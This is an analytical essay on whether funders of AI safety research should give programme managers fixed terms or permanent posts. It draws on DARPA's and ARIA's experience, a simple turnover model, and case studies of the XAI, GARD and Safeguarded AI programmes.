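# Fixed terms or permanent careers for AI safety programme managers

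## What AI safety programme managers do, and what a fixed term changes

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as training a model to do what people intend or studying what goes on inside it, and some concerns law and policy. Foundations and government agencies fund much of this work through grants, and at each funder a programme manager (also called a programme director, program officer or grantmaker) chooses who gets the money. A donor or agency head often holds the formal power of approval, but in practice the programme manager decides, because she has read the proposal, knows the applicants and writes the recommendation that everyone above her relies on.

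Funders differ on how long a programme manager should stay in the post. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, and ARIA, a British agency built on the same model, appoint programme managers for a fixed term of three to five years and then replace them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, hires them into open-ended posts, which they may still leave after a few years.

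The amount of money that depends on programme managers has grown quickly. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Coefficient largely funds. Coefficient alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). This was more than it had planned that spring, when it said in a hiring notice that it expected about $1 billion to cover AI safety and biological risks together (Coefficient Giving, 2026). 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's 2025 total at over $400 million, a figure Coefficient supplied privately, and the two totals may cover different grants.

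Only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. Dividing Coefficient's $1 billion among all of them gives $17 million to $33 million each, not counting other funders' money. Individual teams can handle even more per person. Jake Mendel, a programme manager at Coefficient, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that his team would give over $140 million that year with three investigators. A team that size loses a third of its capacity to judge grants when one person leaves.

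### From an idea to a renewal

A programme manager's work begins well before any application arrives. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, describes identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder for a project that would fill it, and helping that founder get started. His examples of gaps include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He says this active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among the applications that come in.

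A programme manager can help shape projects as well as assess applications. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing on one experiment. Mendel urged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found an ambitious project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. They went on to found a company, Theorem, and say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. This is a single favourable example, which Mendel chose for a post meant to attract job applicants.

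Programme managers then judge the project and the people behind it. 80,000 Hours reports that those in AI safety calculate less than their counterparts in some other areas of philanthropy, and rely on rules of thumb, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Since applicants may not be fully truthful, a careful programme manager also asks former co-workers and neutral experts. The guide offers a composite case in which an applicant's last project collapsed because he screamed at his staff, but he has since taken anger management training and his present team seems content. The funder must decide whether to mark him down and, if it funds him, how to monitor him, and a machine learning textbook won't help with either decision.

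A programme manager can attach conditions to a grant, paying for only part of the work or promising more money if the team reaches a milestone. After the award she may speak to the grantee once a year or every other week. Later she decides whether to renew, and renewals can be very large. Coefficient's programme managers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. People can lose their jobs when a renewal is refused, and the refusal often surprises them. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantees who were shocked when the money stopped, even though they had been warned.

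### Two jobs under one name

The job at DARPA and ARIA differs from the job at a foundation in ways that matter for any argument about terms. A programme manager at either agency designs and runs one or a few time-limited programmes. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) says that the manager usually brings the idea. She spends months defending it, first in her own office and then before the agency's leaders, against a standard list of questions that includes what the work will cost and which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded. If the director and deputy director approve, she publishes the goals, helps choose teams (called "performers" at DARPA and "Creators" at ARIA), sets milestones, visits laboratories and looks for someone to put the results to use.

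She can also stop work partway through. DARPA's ALASA programme aimed to launch small satellites cheaply from an ordinary aircraft. The agency ended development of the launch vehicle in 2015, after tests showed that the propellant was dangerously volatile and while commercial rockets were getting cheaper. In *Become an ARIA Programme Director*, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher (2026), describes a similar role in which programme directors set the direction, build the teams and actively steer the research.

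A foundation officer's portfolio has no set end date at which it is judged. Muehlhauser lists three kinds of grant at Coefficient: incoming proposals, which staff often reshape; renewals, where staff look especially to expand the strongest performers; and new organisations that staff help to create. Many grantees are institutions that have payrolls and leases and hope to still exist in ten years. The officer's most valuable knowledge is who runs them well.

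An end date has a different effect in each job. An ARPA-type manager's term roughly matches the length of a project, although DARPA's *Program Managers* gives a typical stay of under five years and a chapter in *The DARPA Model* gives four to six years for a typical project. A foundation officer's portfolio continues after the officer leaves, and dozens of organisations then depend on someone they don't know for their next budget. DARPA's record with fixed terms therefore cannot settle what a foundation ought to do.

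### Expertise, memory, continuity and careers

AI research moves so fast that a programme manager who left the laboratory four years ago may misjudge which problems are still hard. Replacing programme managers regularly is one remedy. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), deputy chief executive Pippy James argues that limited terms bring a steady supply of new talent, ideas and disciplines. Limited terms might also attract people whom a permanent job would put off. Mendel says that most people who could succeed in research do not want to leave it, and a known return date makes leaving easier.

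But a growing funder can get new expertise by adding people instead of replacing them. In a comment on Mendel's post, a colleague wrote that without him Coefficient would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), because Mendel knew those areas much better than the colleague did. Another commenter complained that most of Coefficient's programme managers still lack the technical understanding of people who work on the hardest parts of the problem, so growth does not guarantee the right mix of expertise. Some expertise also comes only from doing the job. Muehlhauser points to hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and a decade of watching their results. A programme manager who makes three-year grants during a three-year term will see hardly any of them finish before leaving.

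Institutional memory is what a funder still knows about past grants, people and failures after any one person leaves. In its account, DARPA offers an unusual defence of having less of it. Long-serving employees may cite an old failure as proof that something cannot work, when new tools have since made it possible. The agency's example is stealth aircraft, which became practical with new radar-absorbing materials and with computers able to keep an unstable airframe in the air. The account is DARPA's own, based on interviews with its staff, and DARPA chose a success as its example. The argument also suits facts about materials better than facts about people. Knowing that a founder mistreated his last team, or that another funder looked closely and declined, remains useful when technology improves.

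Open-ended posts don't guarantee that a funder will keep its knowledge either. If only one manager has the knowledge and resigns unexpectedly, the funder loses it at a few weeks' notice, whereas a fixed term gives the funder years to prepare the handover of running grants to the next manager.

A funder may see inertia in what a grantee values as continuity. New programme managers at DARPA arrive with no loyalty to existing ideas or research teams, and the agency values their freedom to cut work that isn't making progress. But a research group in the middle of a project has reason to fear this freedom, because it may have hired staff based on an understanding with the previous manager. A long-serving programme manager, however, can leave a whole subfield dependent on one person's taste, and applicants she has turned down twice might welcome a successor.

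A fixed term also affects who benefits from what a programme manager learns. Managers learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that the job can let a person see inside ten organisations at once, compared with one for a board seat. The field gains if managers return to research or found something, while the funder benefits in every later grant if they stay. ARIA expects its programme directors to go back to their fields with the experience to take on bigger problems. But 80,000 Hours cautions that much of the work is confidential and that the experience may count for little outside AI safety, which matters to anyone facing a compulsory exit. A manager near the end of a term may also be looking for her next job among the organisations she funds.

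### The arithmetic of a fixed term

A small illustrative model shows how much the length of the term matters. Suppose a programme manager serves exactly *T* years and starts grants at an even rate throughout, each lasting *g* years. A grant that starts with less than *g* years of the term remaining will still be running when she leaves. Such grants make up a fraction *g/T* of the total, so

probability that a grant meets a change of manager = *g/T* (at most 1).

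Suppose also that a newcomer needs nine months of learning before making a first grant, and that a team of *N* people must replace an average of *N/T* of them each year. The table uses a team of twelve.

| Fixed term | Two-year grants that meet a change of manager | Share of term spent learning | Replacements a year in a team of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 25% | 4 |
| 5 years | 40% | 15% | 2.4 |
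| 8 years | 25% | 9% | 1.5 |

These numbers don't describe a real funder, and the simple formula makes short terms look better than they are. If no grants start during the nine months of learning, they must all start in the rest of the term, and the chance that a two-year grant sees a change of manager rises to 89% for a three-year term, 47% for five years and 28% for eight. A manager could avoid the problem by starting every grant early enough to see it finish. She would have to start them between the end of her learning and the start of her last two years, which gives her three months on a three-year term and 27 months on a five-year term. This favours the ARPA-type job, in which a manager can arrive with an idea and start most of the work early. A foundation officer has much less control over when grants start, because applications and renewals fall due all the time.

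Grantees whose grants are renewed go through even more changes of manager. Epoch AI's new grant follows four years of earlier support from Coefficient and brings the total to seven years. Over seven years, a grantee would go through 2.3 changes of manager on average under three-year terms, 1.4 under five-year terms and 0.9 under eight-year terms.

Some grants would lose their manager under open-ended posts too, because people resign. If managers in these posts left at random after an average of three years, about 49% of two-year grants would lose their manager before the grant ended, compared with 67% under the fixed term. The gap is smaller than the words "permanent" and "temporary" suggest, and nobody would know in advance when a manager in an open-ended post would leave. A fair comparison therefore requires data on how long people in open-ended posts stay.

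Fixed terms also create more hiring work. One DARPA office director estimated yearly turnover at 25%, which is what *N/T* gives for a four-year term, and the agency's account describes hiring as an essential and time-consuming part of its office directors' work. If all 30 to 60 full-time programme managers in AI safety served five-year terms, the field would need 6 to 12 new ones every year to maintain its numbers, and its largest funder already struggles to fill vacancies. Stefanie Tompkins, then director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, estimated that about 30% of new programme managers turn out to be "amazing", and said that nobody can tell beforehand which ones. A fixed term limits the damage from a poor choice, but it also forces the amazing managers to leave.

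## DARPA: three-to-five-year terms

DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers, who oversee thousands of researchers and in 2021 shared a budget of about $3.5 billion. Each wears a badge showing the date they must leave. These details come from *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021), an essay meant to interest other academics in the job. Fisher held it from 2011 to 2014 and later became head of ARIA. The office directors and deputies who supervise programme managers also generally stay four or five years, according to DARPA's 2016 account.

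Ranka writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that the agency must replace about 20% of its managers each year, while one office director estimated turnover at 25%. With 100 managers, that means 20 to 25 new hires a year, or one every two to three weeks. Hiring can be very quick. One office director brought in a candidate on a Wednesday, and the candidate met the agency's director that Friday and had a security clearance and an office the following Monday.

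Congress has given DARPA special hiring powers, which have helped it recruit people who might otherwise have been reluctant to work with the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018). One law lets the agency appoint experts for up to four years and extend their appointments by up to two more, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4092*. It also lets DARPA pay moving costs each year for up to 15 people who arrive and 15 who leave.

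Professors can also come on loan. Tufts University kept paying Fisher's salary and benefits, DARPA reimbursed the university, and she kept her tenure. A manager on loan may spend one day a week on work for the home university. Company employees are worse off because they usually have to resign first (Windham 2019, *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*).

### How long managers stay

Accounts of the limit differ. DARPA's website gives a typical stay of under five years, and Ranka gives three to five. Bruce Draper, who ran one of the agency's AI programmes, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems* that nobody may stay more than five years. Fisher gives a maximum of six. Joshua Elliott, a manager from 2017 to 2023, speaks of four to six in Statecraft's interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*.

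The hiring law explains most of the differences between these figures. It allows a four-year appointment and a two-year extension, so people appointed under it can serve for up to six years, though most managers stay three to five. Draper's five-year limit doesn't fit the law or Elliott's dates very well, and he may have meant the agency's usual practice.

The first contract runs for two years, according to Ranka, who managed programmes at DARPA from 2008 to 2013. The agency can then decline to renew it, which lets it part with a disappointing hire before the three-to-five-year term ends. A manager who feels unsupported can leave at any time.

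Even a five-year stay rarely covers a whole programme. Fisher writes that new managers take one to six months to sell their first programme to the agency's leaders, although Ranka says approval can take years. Technical work then starts about six months after approval, according to Ranka. Without delays, a four-year programme would end four years and seven months to five years after its manager arrived. Only a manager who sells an idea quickly and stays for five years will see the programme finish, and a second programme will almost certainly pass to someone else.

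Fisher's own programme, HACMS, clearly survived her departure. It cost $80 million over four and a half years and used formal verification to build software that is hard to hack. Fisher conceived it, chose the researchers and ran it for the first half. In 2017, three years after she left, professional hackers with inside access to one part of a helicopter's mission computer tried and failed to disrupt the aircraft in flight. Fisher does not describe how the handover went.

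### Testing the agency's reasons

DARPA puts urgency first among the benefits of short terms. One manager, Mike Walker, called the sense of time running out "the heart of the whole thing", because it pushes people to build a prototype before it is perfect. But DARPA also creates urgency through milestones, programmes with set end dates and a contracting office that works to start projects fast, so some of the urgency would probably remain if terms were longer.

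The deadline also encourages managers to start programmes more than to finish them. Elliott told Statecraft that managers think about the next programme as soon as they have sold one, because their time is so short. He says one of his own mistakes was taking on too much. A manager with eight programmes and fourteen attempts to get technology into use will start to neglect some of them.

DARPA also values rotation as a source of new ideas. Fisher writes that after a while the agency has probably "sucked all the surprise out of you". But high turnover may bring in less variety than one would expect, because new managers often already have ties to DARPA. Cheney and Van Atta write in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that technical communities that have long worked with DARPA supply both its contractors and its managers. Departing managers sometimes recommend their own replacements,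 and quite a few managers did DARPA-funded research before they joined.

Managers can also change their minds without being replaced. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of language processing when large language models arrived. He replaced the old system with a language model, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. He still considers it a technical failure that he didn't see the change coming. A newcomer from an AI laboratory might have seen it sooner.

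Fisher adds that nobody stays long enough to build an empire. That is true of any one manager's tenure, but managers have great power while they serve. Ranka compares the post to holding all the top executive jobs in a company at once. Short terms may also shift influence to outsiders who stay longer. Cheney and Van Atta say that communities with long ties to DARPA have special influence on new programmes, and these communities have no fixed terms.

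The evidence is weakest for the freedom to drop old lines of work. Windham confirms that new managers take responsibility for existing programmes and judge for themselves whether to continue them. But DARPA reviews every programme annually, and its directors can stop one at any time. DARPA's account of why it ended its ALASA satellite launcher does not mention a new manager. It also gives no figures for how often new managers cancel inherited work, or how often they are right to do so.

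A programme can suffer when its manager leaves, even if nobody cancels it. Ranka writes that managers typically don't come to DARPA to run other people's programmes, though that is part of the job, and that the real excitement lies in seeing their own idea through. The team may get a new manager who does the reviews properly but has no particular wish for the project to succeed.

DARPA also favours short terms because it thinks people who want a safe career would make the agency more cautious, and short terms put them off. But they put off other people for reasons that have little to do with a taste for risk. Windham mentions parents of school-age children, people whose spouses have careers elsewhere, and professors who worry about leaving their graduate students. He notes that semi-retired people whose children have grown up may find a short term easier to accept.

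### What remains when a manager leaves

Agency and office directors provide some institutional memory. They have typically been programme managers themselves, according to Ranka, and they review each programme against the goals its manager first proposed. They can tell a successor why the agency approved it. But office directors leave as often as programme managers do, so a programme could lose both its manager and her supervisor within a year.

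Support contractors also provide continuity. Each manager works with a team of them, who bring technical and administrative experience. One such contractor, the neuroscientist Yunyan Wang, supported both of the AI programmes described below and at least two others. Someone in her position can know a good deal about why earlier decisions were made, but has no authority to make new ones. DARPA's contracting office also looks for long experience, and its deputy director said that it "is not a training ground".

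DARPA can also extend a line of work through a series of programmes, which Windham describes as multigenerational. If the first programme is promising, a follow-on can take the next step, and if it fails, the agency can stop or change direction. Computer networking remained a priority from the 1960s through the 1980s, a span of at least four five-year terms. A later manager, Phillip Alvelda, came to DARPA partly to build on its earlier work on controlling artificial limbs by thought. But a follow-on needs a new manager who wants to run it, because DARPA's offices can't start a programme without one.

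Some managers come back, which gives DARPA some of the benefits of long service without giving anyone a permanent job. David Gunning served three separate tours, the first in the 1990s, according to DARPA's *The AI Intermediary* (2018). Between tours he worked at Facebook's AI group, among other places, so he returned with recent experience of industry as well as knowledge of the agency. Fisher returned in 2021 as deputy director of the office where she had been a manager.

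Much of what a DARPA manager builds is outside the agency. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs used more than fifty interviews to trace how one DARPA office influenced four semiconductor technologies between 1992 and 2008. She found that its managers built networks. They brought leading scientists together to discuss new directions, funded separate groups working on the same theme, made those groups present their results to one another, and gave new ideas credibility that helped the ideas win funding elsewhere.

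In one of Fuchs's examples, a university researcher, Jason Woo, showed a manager a chart with only two data points on a silicon-germanium material. The manager asked for a third, received it by fax the next day, and sent Woo a small grant. The manager also phoned a scientist at IBM, learned that he was looking at the same effect, and gave him about $2 million. Fuchs suggests that the manager may have been the only person at that stage who knew what all the groups were doing.

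If the manager had left that week, the connection might have been lost, but once the groups had met at a DARPA workshop, they could have carried on without him. Fuchs finds that researchers share information with a manager partly because they know the manager has money to give, so a successor may also rebuild a network faster than an ordinary newcomer.

### Two AI programmes that changed hands

The Explainable AI programme (XAI) aimed to build machine learning systems whose decisions people could understand. An intelligence analyst, for example, needs to know why a system has flagged an event before acting on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, after DARPA had spent a year surveying researchers. Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

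Gunning ran XAI until its midpoint in 2019. Matt Turek then took over, and the programme ended in 2021. The handover had two advantages. Turek had joined the same office in July 2018, which gave him at least several months to watch the programme before he took it over. The first phase was also due to end in late 2018, so the teams were already moving to new work when their manager changed. But Turek's portfolio also included programmes on manipulated media and on giving machines common sense.

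The two managers later wrote a retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), with the programme's lead evaluator and Wang, the support contractor. They describe a plan that changed considerably. In the second phase, each team was supposed to test its system on one of two common problems, but DARPA let the teams work on a wider range. The evaluators built a scoring system to judge how well each team had designed its experiments with users. The psychology team had meant to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, but found this too hard and produced descriptive models instead.

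It is hard to say whether the new manager caused any of this. In mid-2018 DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* still described two areas of challenge problems, which might place the change of plan close to the handover. But Gunning and colleagues write that the advantage of variety became clear "quickly", give no date, and don't connect it with either manager. Other parts of the plan lasted. The programme produced the software toolkit that the web page had promised, along with user studies involving about 12,700 participants. The retrospective is good evidence that XAI continued through the handover, but weaker evidence of how well it went, because both managers were judging their own work.

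GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, dealt with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a machine learning system. At the launch, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with small visual changes, which a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that the manager who started the project had to leave DARPA unexpectedly, and that he took over shortly before the work began.

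The agency had no notice of the change of manager, although a fixed term should at least give a funder plenty. DARPA was fortunate that the replacement, Draper, had spent many years on computer vision and machine learning at Colorado State University, close to the research in which these attacks first appeared. The timing also helped, because no team had to adjust to a new manager halfway through an experiment.

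GARD's broad aim seems to have survived. At launch, DARPA wanted a new generation of defences because existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. About two years later, Draper told Federal News Network that 13 teams were developing better defences, a theory that would cover attacks nobody had yet thought of, and tools to measure how vulnerable a system is. It is impossible to know what Siegelmann would have done differently within the same aim.

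In 2023 Draper expected to leave in about six months, while GARD was to run into 2024, and he said that one of his remaining tasks was to ensure a smooth handoff. He was also preparing for the end of DARPA's involvement. DARPA (2021) had already released GARD's test tools and datasets for anyone to use, and Draper expected two companies, IBM and Two Six, to keep organising work on the main tools after the funding stopped. This is a sensible way to preserve software, but it does much less to preserve a manager's private opinion of which research teams are reliable, because that opinion can't be released publicly.

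### Has turnover harmed the culture?

DARPA's 2016 account says rapid turnover has not harmed the agency's sense of its aims and ways of working, even though it might seem likely to. It attributes this to short terms attracting people who already share those aims. But everyone interviewed for the account had been selected in this way, and people who had left in frustration were unlikely to be among them.

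Elliott, speaking after he had left, is less confident. He thinks DARPA too often counts on "some sort of magic", as if smart people with big budgets were enough. In his view the agency accumulates rules like any other organisation until someone removes many of them, which might take decades. If he is right, replacing a fifth or a quarter of the managers each year doesn't remove old procedures. It may even protect them, because the people who remember why a rule exists will often leave while it is still in force. Elliott would like DARPA to write down its principles and check its procedures against them from time to time.

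Cheney and Van Atta, who studied nine DARPA programmes, find that having few rules makes practice inconsistent between offices and over time. Several of the people they interviewed considered their own programme atypical. Because DARPA's own managers disagree about what is normal there, it is hard to say that turnover has left its culture intact. They also warn that the agency publicises its successes more than its failures, which affects nearly everything outsiders know about it.

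The sharpest complaints came from computing researchers under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Tether tied funding to frequent reviews with fixed targets, and the share that went to university researchers fell by nearly half. Press articles began suggesting that DARPA was dead. Fuchs argues that the critics overlooked the managers' informal methods, which continued almost unchanged even as money moved from universities towards established companies. Her finding supports DARPA's claim with respect to working methods, but it covers only one office and four technologies.

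A director imposed those changes, so turnover among managers didn't cause them, though it may have made them easier. By 2008 Tether had been in charge for seven years, a year longer than the hiring law now lets a manager stay. Under such limits, nearly all the managers a director inherits will have left after seven years, and their successors will have joined under the new policy. Short terms for managers can therefore give more control to a director who stays. A funder should consider this before setting terms for managers but not directors, or the reverse.

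### What a comparison with other funders can show

*An organizational perspective to funding science* (Colatat, 2015) is one of the few studies to measure how DARPA's practices affect the researchers it funds. Colatat interviewed 39 DARPA-funded scientists and programme managers, who said the agency develops its own programmes and manages them through intense personal contact. He then used records of inventions that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disclosed to the university for possible patenting. These records show who worked with whom.

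Colatat matched collaborations that DARPA had funded with similar ones that it had not, and found that DARPA-funded research was at least 6.0 percentage points more likely to involve a novel collaboration. The details of the novel collaborations fitted what interviewees had told him about how managers bring researchers together. The result also fits Fuchs's account of managers as network builders.

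Comparing DARPA's projects with other projects can't show what fixed terms contribute, because all of DARPA's managers have limited terms and DARPA differs from other funders in many other ways, including its workshops, demanding milestones, close supervision and military purpose. Any of these might lead researchers to work with new people. MIT is also an unusual university, and many projects never lead to an invention worth disclosing.

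The result is compatible with opposite views about how long managers should stay. Newcomers might produce more new collaborations because they have no loyalty to existing teams, or experienced managers might produce more because they know which laboratories ought to meet. A researcher could test these explanations by comparing projects that DARPA managers started early and late in their terms, or managers who stayed two years with managers who stayed six. More new collaborations would still not necessarily mean better research, since some old partnerships are worth keeping.

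### Copying the terms

ARIA is not DARPA's only imitator. Because DARPA has changed its goals and rules so often, Fuchs asks what its imitators should copy, and points to the programme managers' informal methods. A new funder would find those methods harder to reproduce than an end date in a contract.

Elliott has his own reasons for caution about creating more agencies like DARPA, although he would accept them if Congress will fund research no other way. He notes that DARPA has a clear mission and a built-in customer with a great deal of money. An imitator in the US Department of Homeland Security collapsed, and people who were involved think its lack of a clear mission was a large part of the problem. Elliott also cites John Pashkowitz, another former manager, who thinks the country needs organisations that bring research results into wide use more than it needs another ARPA.

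Whether the research has a customer also matters for fixed terms. When a DARPA programme ends and its manager leaves, a military service or a company may adopt the work and employ people who understand it. A funder of research with no obvious buyer must preserve that understanding itself or lose it. A new agency also has no former managers to call back and no support staff who have worked for several managers, so its first departures are likely to be harder than DARPA's are now.

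## ARIA: the change of director in the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had one of its first changes of programme director in early 2026. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", had conceived the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, and he handed it over to Nora Ammann, its technical specialist. The programme's goals changed around the same time, but some of those changes began before Ammann took charge, so not all of them show how a new director affects existing work.

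Parliament created ARIA, which began work in 2023. By November 2025 it had recruited 16 programme directors and launched nine programmes, as Lewin reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (2025). The government will give it £1.22 billion between 2027 and 2030.

ARIA typically appoints programme directors for three years and may extend the appointment by two. It recruits them in cohorts, the first of which had eight directors and started in October 2023, according to ARIA's *Our team*. A second cohort followed in April 2025. Fisher has scheduled interviews with finalists for the third cohort for 10 December 2026, and those selected will start in May 2027. Each new director gets about £50 million and designs a programme within or around the research areas that ARIA already funds, according to UK Catalysis Hub's *Future ARIA Programme Directors*. This gives ARIA's research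 some continuity when directors change.

Directors who start together also reach the end of their terms together. The first cohort's three-year terms ended in October 2026, and the third cohort arrives in May 2027. If ARIA had refused every extension, it would have lost half its directors at once and waited seven months for new ones. Extensions of different lengths can spread out the departures, but then some directors get five years and others three.

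### Limits at the top

ARIA's chief executives also have fixed terms. ARIA calls time-limited leadership "a deliberate choice to stay dynamic". Its founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, wrote in *Stay bold, ARIA* (2026) that reaching the end of his term was bittersweet because the agency was still at an early stage. The handover was orderly. Gur announced his departure about eight months before Kathleen Fisher replaced him in February 2026, and he agreed to stay until she was fully in post. ARIA considered 314 applications for the role.

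Term limits for both chief executives and programme directors stop a chief executive from outlasting the directors, as Tony Tether did at DARPA. But they also make a programme more likely to lose its director and the chief executive who backed it at about the same time. Safeguarded AI changed both within a few months. The agency's founding chair then left too, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

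### Why ARIA wants its directors to leave

When ARIA advertised for its second cohort, it said that limited terms ensure urgency, a rotation of new ideas and "a diversity of leadership". It made a fuller case in April 2026 in *Term-limited by design*. A director has a fixed period in which to form a vision, fund a programme and show progress. ARIA argues that this pressure makes directors cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. ARIA says the pressure also leads directors to give grantees clear technical goals and redirect them when necessary.

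Discussing the handover at Safeguarded AI in the article, ARIA says its programmes are "designed to outlive their founders". It believes most organisations expect a leader to carry an idea from its origins to its outcomes because they assume that continuity produces progress, an assumption ARIA does not share.

If Safeguarded AI merely survived its change of director, that would show only that the change did it little harm. To justify making directors leave before their programmes end, ARIA needs to show that a new director often does something useful that the old one would not have done.

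ARIA published the article while preparing to recruit its third cohort, and the article ends with an invitation to register interest. In it, Suraj Bramhavar, who directs a programme on computing hardware, explains why the job appealed to him. He had been running a company based on his own research and disliked having to trade long-term impact against near-term profit. He expected more creative freedom at ARIA. He does not give the job's end date as a reason, so he might have found the job just as attractive without one.

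### Dalrymple's plan

Dalrymple is a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that an AI system is safe. To apply his plan to an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification, such as a cap on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI system would then design software to control the grid and produce a proof that the software will keep to the cap in the modelled grid. A small, trusted program would check the proof.

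The checker would reject a faulty proof, so the engineers don't have to trust the AI system. They still have to trust the checker and get the cap right, and their model of the grid has to be accurate, because a correct proof about a bad model guarantees nothing about the real grid.

Dalrymple also hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" of this kind, which would reduce the risk from AI in general.

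ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. One was a toolkit of mathematical languages for writing models and specifications, software to store them and check proofs, and ways for people to inspect the results. This area also included research by social scientists and lawyers on how society should govern such systems. ARIA chose 22 teams for the theory alone. It then offered £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

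Another area was machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* archive describes a plan to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would train AI systems to do the modelling and proving. ARIA would first fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

Nine research teams began a first phase of work in the remaining area, applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Possible uses included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA planned a second phase with a new call for proposals.

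The programme started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027, about 14 months after Dalrymple's three-year appointment was due to end. ARIA therefore had to extend his term or find a successor, and it had reason to prepare for a handover from the beginning.

### Dropping the machine learning area

In November 2025, while Dalrymple was still in charge, ARIA dropped the machine learning area. He explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable.

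Shortly before the deadline for second-phase applications, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could. He quickly agreed, and Gur approved the decision on a call.

The £18 million was about 30% of the programme's budget, so this was a large change of plan by a sitting director. Like Joshua Elliott at DARPA, Dalrymple abandoned a major part of his own programme when the technology changed. He says a colleague suggested stopping immediately, and he doesn't mention his term, so his account doesn't support the argument ARIA could make that its limit on terms had made him more decisive.

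The teams that had spent months on their proposals lost their chance at the £18 million, although ARIA had paid for the preparation. If Dalrymple was right that he would probably have chosen none of them, stopping early at least saved them from finishing applications that were unlikely to succeed.

ARIA kept the money in the programme and moved it to the toolkit. Dalrymple wanted to extend the toolkit beyond physical systems, such as power grids, to the verification of software and computer hardware. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security, to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on. He cited Fisher's HACMS programme at DARPA as a precedent, and thought AI could make such work faster and cheaper.

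### The handover

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director between January and April 2026. ARIA says Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years, but he joined in October 2023, so it was about two and a half at most. His three-year appointment still had at least five months left, and ARIA could have extended it. ARIA writes on its *Safeguarded AI* page that he "decided to transition" to being a technical adviser. The term limit therefore didn't force him to leave when he did, though he may have chosen the timing partly because he knew he would have to leave eventually. ARIA presents the change as an example of its fixed terms at work, but it could equally be an example of a director choosing to change jobs.

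Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it formally began. She had co-founded and led PIBBSS, a research organisation that brought people from other disciplines into AI safety. In *New Executive Team & Board*, she wrote that she hadn't considered leaving until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply for the post at ARIA. By 2026, according to ARIA, she had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him. She knew the grantees and had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine learning area.

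She had therefore worked more closely with her predecessor than Matt Turek had with his before he took over DARPA's Explainable AI programme. She also received the authority to act on what she knew, which a DARPA support contractor does not have.

Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser, so Ammann could still ask him why he had made a particular choice. A funder can't easily do this when a former manager has gone to a competitor or signed a strict confidentiality agreement. But a founder who stays on may also make it harder for his successor to abandon the founder's ideas.

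ARIA also promised the toolkit teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. This was probably the most useful protection for the researchers, who had salaries to pay whoever ran the programme. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active. The closed ones may have reached their planned end.

Other staff also hold some of the programme's knowledge. ARIA gives every director a technical specialist and a programme specialist, who manages the projects and comes from Pace, a consultancy. ARIA is now inviting bids for the work Pace does. *Programmatic + Operational Support Partner RFP* says that ARIA wants a partner in place before the third cohort starts. If Pace loses the contract, Safeguarded AI could, in its final year, lose the people who know its schedules and paperwork, even if its director stays.

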